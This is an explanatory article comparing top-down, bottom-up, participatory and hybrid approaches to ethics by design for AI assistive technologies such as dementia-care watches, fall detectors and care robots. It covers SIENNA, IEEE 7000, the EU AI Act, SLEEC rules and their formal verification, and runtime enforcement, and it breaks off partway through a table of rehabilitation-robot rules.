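# Ethics by design for AI-based assistive technologies: top-down, bottom-up and participatory approaches compared

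## What ethics by design means for assistive systems

Ethics by design means building ethical considerations into a technology during development, instead of judging it once it is finished. Engineers, ethicists and care researchers have applied the idea to assistive devices, especially those whose software makes some decisions for an old, ill or disabled person. They disagree about how to do it. Some begin from principles and rules, some train systems on cases, some design with the people affected, and some try to combine these approaches.

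One design decision illustrates what the approaches disagree about. In a care home for people with dementia, a resident wearing a smart watch sets off for the dining room and takes a wrong turning. The watch detects this and shows her which way to go, but she keeps walking the wrong way. The watch can now prompt her again or call a nurse. Another prompt gives her a further chance to find the way by herself, but she may wander for longer. A call brings help, but it also takes a nurse away from somebody else and discloses the resident's location. Somebody has to decide how many prompts may fail before the system assumes that the wearer will stay lost and alerts a caregiver, and no choice of number is ethically neutral. *AI-assisted ethics?* (Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) examines this question with a computer simulation built around a watch of this kind.

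### Devices that act partly on their own

Assistive technology is any product or system, even a walking stick, that helps a person with a disability, illness or age-related impairment to do things or to live more independently. Intelligent assistive technology (IAT) is assistive technology that computes, communicates over a network and selects some of its own actions. The experts whom Schicktanz and colleagues interviewed found it hard to define clearly and gave reminder systems, orientation systems, smart-home applications and robots as examples. In 2026, IAT includes care robots and home-monitoring sensors. It also includes assistants built on large language models, the software behind chatbots, when they describe a photograph aloud to a blind user or turn an official letter into plain language for someone with a learning disability. *Empowerment in structures* (2025), which draws on interviews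 with experts in Germany, reports that IAT has become more common in dementia care.

Many assistive products called "intelligent" are less sophisticated than the label suggests. Intelligent assistive technology (IAT) does not have to use machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, and Schicktanz and colleagues report that existing IAT more often runs on conventional algorithms. For example, a watch that counts failed prompts and calls a nurse after the third qualifies as IAT without any machine learning.

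These devices are all somewhat autonomous: they carry out some actions without asking anybody, within limits that people have set, and leave others to a person. The watch prompts and calls on its own, but the nurse decides what to do on arrival. In *Ethical and Social Issues in Co-Intelligent Monitoring and Assistive Technologies*, the final report of a German research project on dementia care, Schicktanz, Kirste and colleagues call such systems "co-intelligent". Unlike fully automated systems, they rely on both the machine's analysis and a person's interpretation and response to assess a situation. Devices with the same purpose can differ in how much the machine does alone. Another system for disoriented residents might lock a door based on its estimate of the resident's cognitive state, without a nurse judging the situation first. Engineers describe such differences as levels of automation,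 which range from a person deciding everything to the system deciding alone. That term is useful here because "autonomy" can also mean the resident's own, which the resident may lose. From here on, "autonomy" by itself means the person's.

### The values in one prompt

A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system or is affected by it. For the watch, stakeholders include the resident, her relatives, the nurses, the other residents and the company that runs the home. Five values come up repeatedly when people discuss what stakeholders are entitled to expect from such a system: autonomy, safety, privacy, well-being and fairness.

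Ienca, Kressig and colleagues (2017), in *Proactive Ethical Design for Neuroengineering, Assistive and Rehabilitation Technologies*, distinguish decisional autonomy, the capability to make decisions without restraint from others, from executional autonomy, the capability to carry out a chosen course of action. When the watch points the resident towards the dining room, it supports her executional autonomy by helping her get where she has chosen to go. If it calls a nurse she did not want, it may restrict her decisional autonomy. A designer who writes "supports autonomy" in a specification has not yet said which kind the watch should protect when the two conflict.

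Safety is a reason to call early, but it has to be made measurable before a watch can act on it. Translating an abstract value into something a system can measure or a designer can test is called operationalisation. A lack of safety could be measured by the minutes a resident spends disoriented or by falls, and the best number of prompts may depend on which measure is used.

The German project's report describes privacy as essentially a person's right to be by herself in certain contexts and to be left in peace. A nurse call discloses the resident's location, and the watch has to track her movements constantly to work. Well-being covers how all this feels to her, which designers can badly misjudge. Schicktanz and colleagues recount earlier research in which COACH, a system that prompted people with dementia through washing their hands, produced only fear and anger in some cases. Fairness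 matters because there are few nurses. If a watch calls a nurse at its wearer's first wrong turn, another resident goes without that nurse's attention.

People also rank these values differently. In interviews, Schicktanz and colleagues found that one group of people with dementia wanted directions from such a device but did not want it to message third parties or limit where they could walk. Others would accept any technology that kept them from wandering, including tracking and alarms, because it relieved their carers. The number of prompts that suits the first group is unlikely to suit the second. A value profile is a model of which values matter to one user and how that user ranks or weighs them.

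The five values should not be treated as a complete list either. The German project interviewed ten people with dementia, ten relatives and ten health professionals, extracted 44 values from what they said and condensed these into 18 core values. Care and empathy, neither of which is among the five, were at the centre of the researchers' map of how the values influence one another. Thirty interviews in one country cannot show what people with dementia value in general, but they do show that a list drawn up beforehand can leave out values that emerge from interviews with the people concerned.

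### The design process and the system's decisions

Definitions of ethics by design turn out to be about two different objects, and much of the confusion in the literature starts here.

Some writers treat ethics by design as a way of running a development project. *Adopting Ethics by Design*, from the European research project TechEthos on emerging technologies, describes including ethical principles in design and development to prevent problems that have usually been discovered only after deployment. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) extends the approach to monitoring a system in use, and includes regulatory requirements as well as moral principles among the things to build in.

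The argument for starting early is largely practical. Ethical evaluation that waits for the finished device, which Ienca and colleagues call reactive, comes when little or nothing can still be changed. They add that researchers have traced the low uptake of some technologies for dementia and frailty to a lack of earlier ethical and social thinking. They acknowledge one advantage of the reactive approach: it deals with concrete problems and avoids speculation about futures that may never come. A team might well fail to predict a reaction like the anger that COACH provoked. Ienca and colleagues therefore treat early and late evaluation as complementary.

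Other writers apply the term "ethics by design" to the machine's own decisions and behaviour. *Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the methods, algorithms and tools that enable autonomous agents to reason about the ethical aspects of their decisions, plus the means to guarantee that an agent's behaviour stays within given moral bounds. This definition falls within machine ethics, the study of whether and how people can make a machine's own decisions follow moral standards.

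In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) welcomed efforts to make engineers aware of the values they build in, but thought them insufficient. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, and different companies supply its parts, so perhaps no single person understands how the whole will respond to a new situation. If nobody can foresee the situations a machine will face, its designers cannot decide in advance what it should do, and it needs some capacity to assess whether its options are ethically acceptable. Allen and colleagues set aside the question of whether a machine could be a genuine moral agent, since it would be enough for it to act as if it were one.

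How far this argument applies depends on the device. A Yale Scientific article on Wallach's views gives the example of an elder-care robot whose patient refuses to take medication. As long as the robot has limited autonomy and limited sensitivity to its surroundings, its designers can anticipate such situations and program the response directly. The case for building moral judgement into the machine grows stronger as situations become harder to predict. They are much easier to predict for a watch with two possible actions than for a language-model assistant that users can ask about anything.

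"Ethics by design" can refer to a system's own moral reasoning or to the process of designing the system, and the two are easy to confuse. *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly* quotes the definition by Dignum and colleagues, which concerns agents that reason about ethics, and then recommends value sensitive design. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines value sensitive design as an approach to designing technology that accounts for human values throughout the design process. Designers can apply it to a device that does no moral reasoning. *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap* calls value sensitive design the most prominent ethics by design approach, so a reader who knew only the definition by Dignum and colleagues would misunderstand the term there.

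With the simple watch, sliding from the design process to the device's decisions does little harm, because the number of prompts a team agrees on in a meeting is also the standard the watch acts on. But a team may consult every stakeholder with great care and still pick a measure of safety that makes the watch behave absurdly. A system that keeps learning after delivery may end up acting on a standard that no meeting ever approved. And an engineer who consulted nobody might pick a good number, though the residents would have reason to object to how she chose it. Evidence that a process was inclusive is therefore weak evidence about what the device does, and vice versa.

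Research ethics is also distinct from ethics by design. Ienca and colleagues observe that existing guidelines mostly cover how to develop assistive technology ethically and give engineers little help in developing technology that itself promotes ethical values. For example, a company can obtain proper consent from every test user and still sell a watch that calls a nurse far too readily.

### How values get into a device

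Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who helped to develop value sensitive design, distinguished three accounts of how values enter a technology, which Schicktanz and colleagues summarise. On the embodied account, designers build the values in. If they set a watch to call after one failed prompt, their preference for safety reaches every home that buys it. On the exogenous account, users determine the values once the technology is in place. One home might consult the location records only to find a lost resident, while another uses the same records to check how fast its nurses respond. The interactional account considers the combined effect of what designers and users do.

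As Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* sets out, value sensitive design takes the interactional position, which seems to fit the watch best. Designers decide whether the number of prompts can be adjusted, by whom and within what limits, and the home then adjusts it. Ethics by design would have little purpose if the exogenous account were wholly true, because users would impose their own values on whatever the designers produced. Under the embodied account alone, a good enough team could settle everything before the first sale. Schicktanz and colleagues see all three accounts in current AI design.

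### Top-down, bottom-up and the other labels

A developer cannot tell from any of this how to proceed. The usual terms for the possible approaches come from machine ethics. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies for getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents.

In the top-down case, as the same three explained a year later, developers encode an ethical theory in software and use it to rank the machine's options. The theory might be utilitarianism, which requires an agent to maximise utility, or Kant's categorical imperative, which requires that everyone could act on the same maxim. In the bottom-up case, developers train the machine on many moral problems with their solutions instead of giving it a theory, roughly as children acquire a moral sense. A bottom-up watch might learn from records of when experienced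 nurses stepped in and when they held back. A hybrid, as Schicktanz and colleagues describe it, keeps a few basic rules fixed, such as never harming a person, and lets the system learn that one user puts privacy first and another safety. Colin Allen, in a publication of the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), held that moral agency itself mixes top-down and bottom-up processes, often on different time scales, and that engineers were still a long way from building equally sophisticated hybrids.

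So far, "top-down" and "bottom-up" have described how a machine makes decisions, but the terms soon spread to the design process. Schicktanz and colleagues first use "top-down" for moral norms turned into algorithms, and later in the same paper for general principles that are too abstract to guide a design team. Ienca and colleagues write of "bottom-up and user-driven approaches" to design, meaning that users shape the product, whether or not it contains a learning algorithm. Roberts (2023), in *Contextualizing Artificially Intelligent Morality*, summarises a paper that discusses the labels from theoretical, technical and political perspectives at once. As a result, one author could call a watch bottom-up because residents helped to design it, while another could call the same watch top-down because it follows a fixed rule about prompts.

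The sections below use the terms more narrowly:

- A **top-down approach** fixes values, principles or rules first, by theory, experts, standards or law, and then applies them, either to the design or to the system's decisions. One form such rules take is the SLEEC rule (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural): "when the resident leaves her route, prompt her, unless she is near an open stairwell". The "unless" clause, which cancels or replaces what the rule would otherwise require, is a defeater.
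- A **bottom-up approach** is one in which the system learns its moral behaviour from cases, choices or feedback. The term never refers here to consulting users.
- A **participatory approach** is one in which the people affected help to decide what the technology should do and which values it should serve. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, for instance, proposes that ethicists and older users work with the design team throughout a project.
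- A **hybrid approach** sets a fixed framework of values within which the system learns how a particular user weighs them.

| Approach | Where the values come from | Who states them | When they become fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down, applied to the design | Ethical theory, standards, law | Experts, standards bodies, legislators | Before design work begins |
| Top-down, applied to the system's decisions | The same sources, rewritten as rules | Ethicists and lawyers, together with engineers | Before the system goes into use |
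| Bottom-up | Cases, choices and feedback | Nobody; the examples carry them implicitly | During training, or never if learning continues |
| Participatory | The experience and wishes of the people affected | Stakeholders, together with designers | In the course of the design work |
| Hybrid | A shared framework and one user's preferences | Experts or stakeholders state the framework; the user's choices supply the weights | The framework before use, the weights during use |

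## Setting requirements from principles, standards and law

People who start from fixed principles usually have in mind an ordinary engineering team that has a deadline, probably includes nobody who has studied ethics, and disagrees about what matters. A list of requirements that already reflects wide agreement gives every team the same minimum to meet, however well or badly its own discussions go. The developers of SIENNA, the European method described below, add that because engineers generally lack training in ethical analysis, giving them defined tasks works better than asking them to philosophise.

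A list also gives outsiders something to check. Dainow and Brey (2021), in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, hold that independent third parties should be able to audit both a system's decisions and the way its developers worked. That is hard if the developers can finish the device first and then choose the values it happens to satisfy.

The strongest argument for mandatory minimum requirements in assistive technology is that some users are in no position to bargain. *Towards an Ethical Framework for the Design and Development*, by Murphy, Gordon and colleagues, describes two such users, invented to help designers think. John is a software developer with low vision who uses a wheelchair. He worries about where his voice assistant sends his family's recordings, but he keeps it because it is the only device of its kind that he can operate. Mary, who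 has a mild cognitive impairment, enjoys testing a smart pill box but does not fully understand what happens to her data. Because John has no alternative and Mary would not know what to ask for, a minimum that every manufacturer has to meet protects them without requiring them to negotiate.

### SIENNA's six values and 63 tasks

SIENNA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of new technologies, included guidance on ethics by design in its proposals for AI and robotics (SIENNA, 2021). Dainow and Brey wrote a version of this guidance for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. The European Commission adopted the method only informally. It requested Dainow and Brey's document, which AI4People cites as a Commission paper, but the document carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. Applicants with AI projects must answer the Commission's ethics questions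 but need not use this method.

Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the method as a five-level model that runs from abstract to specific. The first level consists of six values. The second contains requirements, which are conditions a system must meet to respect those values, and the third contains guidelines, which are mostly tasks for the developers. At the fourth level, the team maps these tasks onto the development methodology it already uses. The fifth consists of specific tools, such as a standard form for documenting a dataset.

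| Value | Main requirements | A possible consequence for an assistive device |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency (autonomy, dignity, freedom) | Leave basic decisions about their lives to users; do not deceive or manipulate them, or purposely foster attachment | A companion robot does not plead with its owner to stay |
| Privacy and data governance | Process data lawfully, collect no more than necessary, secure it | A reminder system does not record conversations |
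| Fairness | Look for bias in data and algorithms; serve people with different abilities as far as possible | A speech interface works for people with slurred speech |
| Individual, social and environmental well-being | Do not unduly reduce anyone's psychological or emotional well-being; consider the environment and safety at work | A prompting system that frightens its users goes back for redesign |
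| Transparency | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and what it can and cannot do; keep decisions traceable | A robot's voice does not pass for a nurse on the telephone |
| Accountability and oversight | Let people supervise and override the system; plan how to detect and stop unwanted effects | Staff can see why a watch called them and can switch the function off |

Dainow and Brey write some of these requirements with a capitalised "MUST" and others with "should". Even the strict ones can have exceptions. For example, a system must allow human oversight unless its developers give compelling reasons why it needs none.

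The method then assigns 63 tasks to six phases of development: two to specifying objectives, five to specifying requirements, 21 to high-level design, six to data collection, 21 to detailed design and construction, and eight to testing. In the first phase, the team compares the system's purpose with the six values, preferably with an ethicist, and asks outside stakeholders what problems they foresee. If the purpose is fundamentally incompatible with the values, the project should stop there. In the second phase, the team checks its planned tools and techniques against the requirements, assesses the ethical risks, and names the people who will carry out the later tasks. The team has to be stricter when the stakes are higher. Dainow and Brey expect a system that approves loans to explain every decision, but expect less from one that manages appointments.

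During high-level design, the team settles the system's architecture and may have to add functions that the device does not need for its main job, such as a log of its decisions. A robot that obeys voice commands also gets a spoken emergency stop. When collecting data, the team assumes the data are biased or incomplete until it has shown otherwise. During construction, it documents the code, limits access to personal data and checks the algorithms for bias. During testing, it checks whether users understand the system's limits and realise that they are not dealing with a person. A device that works but fails an ethical requirement counts as unfinished, and the team fixes the failure as it would any other bug.

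This is more concrete than a list of values, but in 2021 it was largely untried. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that developers had little experience using ethics by design in actual projects.

### Privacy in a home fall detector

Suppose a company plans a device that detects when an old woman living alone has fallen and alerts her daughter. The value of privacy leads to a requirement for data minimisation, which means the device may process only data relevant and necessary for its purpose.

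Which data are necessary depends on the purpose, so the first phase, when the company writes the purpose down, matters more than it seems to. If the purpose is "let the family know how she is", almost any data will count as necessary, while "get help to her after a fall" rules out most data. In the second phase the team compares sensors. A camera would show a fall clearly, but it would also show everything else that happens in the room. Murphy and colleagues give the example of checking whether a busy path is clear of traffic, where a motion sensor may work as well as a camera. The team decides to try a motion sensor, knowing that it may raise more false alarms.

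In high-level design, the team designs the device to analyse movements inside the home and send out only alerts. For data collection, the team needs recordings of falls, with the consent of the people who fall. If these are all healthy young volunteers, the detector may not recognise somebody sliding out of a wheelchair. During construction, the engineers look for places where personal data could leak unnoticed. Dainow and Brey mention error logs, which may record whatever data the program was handling when it failed.

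By now the team can write a requirement that a tester can check:

> Over 30 days in a test flat, the device sends nothing out of the home except fall alerts and a daily battery report. An alert contains the time, the room and the device's number. The device deletes movement data after ten minutes unless it has detected a fall.

The tester records all outgoing traffic, inspects the memory at intervals and stages some falls. The device fails if it sends even one extra item of data or keeps a recording for more than ten minutes. Murphy and colleagues would add that a laboratory is a poor substitute for a real home, so the company should repeat the test in people's homes.

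### The IEEE 7000 process

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, published IEEE 7000 in 2021 after five years of development. The standard prescribes steps for each project to identify and rank its own values, whereas SIENNA gives every project the same six. The International Organization for Standardization adopted IEEE 7000 in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

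Jansen and colleagues divide it into five processes. Engineers first explore the context: who will use the system or feel its effects, which partners will handle the data, and whether the project is ethically feasible. Next, the team and the stakeholders identify the relevant values, using ethical theories as prompts, an aid researchers have since tested in experiments. Utilitarian questions bring out harms and benefits, questions from virtue ethics concern the device's effect on people's character, and questions from duty ethics concern the principles people hold. The team groups the answers and ranks them, taking into account both human rights and the company's own principles.

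In the third process, the team turns the ranked values into ethical value requirements, which state in technical or organisational terms what has to be true for a value to hold. For the fall detector, a requirement might be that the resident decides who learns of her fall. In the fourth process, risk-based design, the team looks for threats to that requirement and derives system requirements to control them. An alert might go out before the resident can object, so the device gives her 30 seconds to cancel it. If she does nothing, the alert is sent, because she may be unconscious. In the fifth process, which runs alongside the others, the team keeps a record so that an auditor can trace the 30-second delay back to the value it protects.

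The IEEE 7000 procedure can pick up a concern such as not wanting to frighten one's daughter, which a team working through SIENNA's list might easily miss. However, two companies can both follow the standard and rank safety and privacy in opposite orders. An auditor can therefore confirm that both did the required work without confirming that their devices offer equal protection. IEEE 7000 is also less purely top-down than SIENNA, because stakeholders supply some of the values. It still belongs in this section because the team settles and ranks the values before applying them to the design.

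### What EU law fixes

A company may ignore both methods, but it must comply with the EU's AI Act if its product counts as an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as amended by the Digital Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A fall detector trained on recordings of falls fits this definition. A watch that counts failed prompts and then calls a nurse probably does not, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. The wearer's protection under the Act therefore depends partly on how the engineers built the watch, although the consequences for her may be the same either way.

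The Act also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory prototype can therefore fall outside the Act at the stage for which Dainow and Brey wrote their voluntary guidance, but the exemption does not cover a trial in residents' homes.

Article 5 prohibits AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if it materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban covers effects as well as objectives, so the company need not have intended the distortion. A companion robot that persuades a confused owner to hand over her savings would be a clear case. A watch that directs its wearer to the dining room also changes her behaviour, but it does not harm her. Dainow and Brey are stricter than the law in one respect,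 because they rule out deliberately stimulating attachment to a system even if nobody can show significant harm.

Most of the EU AI Act's detailed design duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. One of these laws covers medical devices, which can include products that monitor or compensate for a disability. Classification depends on the purpose the manufacturer states, so a fall detector sold for medical monitoring may be high-risk, while the same hardware sold as a household alarm may not be.

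The Omnibus clarified what counts as a safety component. According to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used solely for convenience or for aspects of user assistance unrelated to safety does not count, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. An outside assessment that concerns only radio interference does not make a wireless device high-risk. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Omnibus removes products under machinery law, which can include care robots, from the direct application of the AI Act and lets the Commission add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI through machinery law instead. Health and safety are much narrower than SIENNA's six values.

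A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses, including emotion recognition, so a robot that infers its owner's mood from her face may qualify. It also covers AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, but probably not a watch that calls a nurse within a care home.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. A care home that uses such a system must assign oversight to competent staff, but a private household may have nobody to do it. The Act does not count people who use a system for purely personal purposes as deployers, so a daughter who installs one for her mother has no duty under the Act to oversee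 it.

Article 16 requires providers of high-risk systems to meet the accessibility requirements of two EU directives. One covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies, and the other covers listed consumer products and services, such as smartphones and banking. Care robots as such are not listed, so the article may do less for their users than its wording suggests. Dainow and Brey's broader call for universal accessibility is only a recommendation.

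As of October 2026, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. This is 16 months later than originally planned. For products under Annex I, including AI medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a date that Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* had already reported from the negotiations. Manufacturers of medical devices do not yet know their full obligations, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection and the Act's own requirements can be limited.

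Other duties are already in force. The ban on exploiting vulnerability has applied since February 2025. AKOS notes that the postponement does not cover the transparency duties for AI systems that interact directly with people, which matters for companion robots and chatbots. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018, and the AI Act does not change it. Data minimisation in the fall detector is therefore already a legal duty, whether or not the device is high-risk.

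### From a principle to a number

The main objection to the top-down approach is that general principles leave most concrete design choices open. For example, a designer cannot derive a ten-minute limit on data storage from the principle of privacy or from the legal duty to keep only necessary data. Prem (2023), in *From ethical AI frameworks to tools*, finds many of the dozens of published proposals too abstract to translate easily into designs. He compares them to principlism in medical ethics, the practice of reasoning from a few general principles, and points out that such principles do not include a method for applying them.

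Besides being vague, the fall detector's list of requirements contains two that conflict. If the device misses a fall, the daughter will want to know why. Dainow and Brey ask developers to make it possible, where they can, to return to an earlier state of the system and work out what it would have done. But the device will have deleted the movement data after ten minutes because it detected no fall. They write that data minimisation should never serve to avoid accountability, and that developers should achieve accountability without harming privacy. Both demands are reasonable, but the team cannot tell from them how long to keep the data. Somebody involved in drafting the document seems to have wanted more detail too, since a stray comment in the published section on privacy calls for recommendations tailored to different types of data.

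The objection also weakens the case based on bargaining power. If the manufacturer decides what "necessary" means, Mary is no better placed to contest its interpretation than she was to negotiate in the first place.

SIENNA's developers accept that their requirements need interpretation, but say they kept them general because nobody can foresee every application of AI. They argue that engineers do not dismiss a requirement that software be reliable just because it does not specify how to build it. SIENNA's developers also distinguish routine issues, which arise in almost any project and can be handled through standard tasks, from special ones. They recommend an early ethical impact assessment for special issues, preferably by an ethicist working with the AI system's developers.

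The comparison with reliability holds only in part. Engineers have common measures of reliability, such as the average time between failures, and agree that a longer time is better. There is no such agreement about whether storing ten minutes of movement data is better than storing a day's worth. The distinction between routine and special issues is more convincing. Removing personal data from error logs and checking whether the recordings include wheelchair users are routine tasks that a team without a list could easily forget. Special issues include whether the daughter should hear about a fall that her mother would rather keep to herself, and how many prompts should fail before a watch calls a nurse. In assistive technology, such issues are often the main thing the designers have to decide.

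A company could ask an independent board to set criteria for weighing the values before the engineers start, though people disagree about whether ethics experts should have that role. It could also write its principles as SLEEC rules, whose "unless" clauses state in advance when safety overrides privacy. Somebody would still have to choose the exceptions, but a nurse or a relative could read them and object before the device acted on them.

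## Writing moral rules into the system

A team that has written its principles as rules can also make the machine act on them. Nurses and relatives can check a rule such as "call for help within four minutes of a fall", and software can compare it with all the other rules and report any conflict before the device reaches anybody's home. If the device later fails to call, an investigator can work out which rule applied and when the device broke it. A system trained on nurses' past decisions might do better on average, but it would contain no written rules for a nurse to read and dispute.

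The SLEEC method is the most developed version of this approach for care robots. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method using a robot that helps people to dress. Stakeholders identify the relevant principles, match these to what the robot can do, and draft simple rules. They then look for concerns that the drafts raise, deal with conflicts, and add exceptions.

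### From autonomy to an emergency call

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) extends the method into a process that ends with a formal check of the robot's design. Its example is ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction), a prototype home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI's developers worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two tasks: helping to cook a simple pasta dish, and calling emergency support if the user falls or a fire breaks out.

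One principle that bears on the emergency call is respect for autonomy. No sensor can detect autonomy, so the stakeholders choose a concrete proxy for it, the user's assent to the call. The robot then needs a capability for detecting that proxy, and ALMI's speech recognition can register whether she agrees. The stakeholders can now write a rule with a main clause that protects her from harm and a defeater, beginning with "unless", that protects her autonomy: when the robot detects a person on the floor, it calls emergency support, unless she does not assent.

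Capabilities and rules affect each other. A camera that can recognise a fall also films visitors, so the team needs a rule about privacy. A robot that can tell when somebody is unwell should be able to fetch help, so the team may have to add a communication channel. If the team cannot find compatible rules and capabilities, Calinescu and colleagues want the team to cancel the robot, which they consider a good outcome.

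A proxy can be a poor substitute for the principle it represents. A woman may refuse a call because she does not realise she has broken her hip, or agree to one because she is confused. But the method records which proxy stands for which principle, so a doctor on the panel can challenge the choice.

The rules use a restricted form of English that software can process. The one for mealtimes reads "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". In ordinary words, the three rules that Calinescu and colleagues use as their sample are these:

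| When this happens | The robot must | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| The user's scheduled mealtime arrives | Tell her within 10 minutes | She is busy with something it should not interrupt; then remind her later |
| The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | She does not assent; then do not call for 4 minutes |

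### Two faults in three rules

The rules for smoke and falls each look sensible alone, but a check shows that they can conflict. The checking tool translates the rules into a notation for events in time and searches for pairs that the robot cannot always obey together. If the user has fallen and does not agree to a call, and the smoke alarm then sounds, one rule requires the robot to make the call and the other forbids it.

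The timing that Calinescu and colleagues give for this clash does not match their table. Their text refers to a three-minute ban on calling and to an alarm within three minutes of the fall, but the table sets the ban at four minutes. Under the table's rules, if the woman falls at 12:00 and does not assent, the robot may not call before 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot has to call by 12:03, so it must break one of the rules. If the alarm sounds at 12:03, the robot has until 12:05 and can obey both rules by calling in the last minute. The two rules therefore conflict only if the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall.

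Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. After a fall at 12:00, the robot could then call from 12:01, and the deadline for any later alarm would be 12:02 at the earliest. The rules can still conflict if the alarm comes first. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:00 and the robot has not called when the woman falls at 12:01:30, the ban lasts until 12:02:30, past the 12:02 deadline for the alarm. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids this conflict, but the rule allows it to wait up to two minutes.

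This repair also applies when there is no smoke. If a woman slips, is unhurt and tells the robot not to call, the robot now has to respect her refusal for one minute instead of four. The team could have kept the four minutes by making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban. The tool can find the clash but not determine which repair treats her better, so Calinescu and colleagues want engineers to resolve such faults together with the stakeholders.

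A second tool examines the whole set of rules. It translates them into formal logic and compares them with two lists that people have drawn up, one of harms the robot must prevent and one of functions it must still be able to perform. One of these functions is to call for help when someone has collapsed. But an unconscious woman cannot assent, so the defeater applies and the robot may not call. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that it could never call emergency services for her. Read literally, the table lifts the ban after four minutes, but no rule then requires a call, so she may lie there indefinitely.

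"Does not assent" covers both a refusal and silence, and whoever wrote the rule was presumably thinking of a refusal. The repaired rule separates them:

> When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she is responsive and does not assent; in that case do not call for one minute.

To follow the rule, the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using its perception software to check for a response.

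When Calinescu and colleagues describe how the robot would enforce the corrected rule, they write that it blocks the call unless the user assents, but they omit the test of responsiveness. They also give the smoke alarm priority, which the written rules do not. A programmer who followed this description instead of the table would reintroduce the original fault.

Some evidence suggests that non-programmers can take part in this work. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, gave eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist, a psychologist and a doctor, descriptions of several systems and asked them to write rules. The group wrote 233 rules and, using the second tool together with the researchers, found 40 faults in them. Participants found writing in the rule language difficult and slow, partly because the software did not flag mistyped names or undefined events. The researchers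 improved the software and tested it on four people, who all resolved faults faster than with the old version. A comparison of two versions of one program by four people cannot show that a care home could do this unaided. The study gives stronger evidence that non-programmers can read the rules than that they can write them.

### An emergency call one minute late

A consistent set of rules only helps if the robot's design follows it. To check this, engineers describe the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning. A tool then compares the behaviour that the diagram allows with the rules. If it finds a violation, it prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of events that leads to the violation.

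Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical design whose engineers have inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The counterexample runs as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the fall | Mealtime arrives; the user is free, so the robot tells her; a minute later it starts to fetch ingredients |
| 0 minutes | The user falls |
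| 3 minutes | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 minutes | The user assents, and the robot calls emergency support |

The deadline was four minutes. The engineers might never have seen the fault in a demonstration, because it appears only when a fall coincides with an errand. They can also see from the trace what to change, since the ingredients took three of the five minutes.

All this concerns a model of the robot. If the real robot's camera system misclassifies a woman on the floor as a rug, the software never registers the event "person on the floor", and the robot breaks no rule by doing nothing. Calinescu and colleagues list how to link concepts such as consent to a robot's low-level actions among the unsolved problems.

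### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

Engineers can also enforce the rules while the system is running. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a separate program that runs alongside a robot's own software. It turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "too warm" for a room at 26 °C or above. It determines which rules apply and passes any resulting obligation to the robot, which carries it out before its planned actions. The robot's other software can be of any kind, including machine learning. The people in charge can replace a rule without rebuilding the robot.

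The researchers' scenario is a rehabilitation centre where a humanoid robot guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals. A smart watch on the patient's wrist sends the robot data such as heart rate and glucose trends. Nine rules constrain what it does:

| When | Default rule | "Unless" clauses, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Patient is ready: greet her in her language and start | She wants privacy: close the door first. Room too warm: ask to keep the door open. Permission not asked: do nothing |
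| Start of training | She has agreed to an open door: greet her and start | – |
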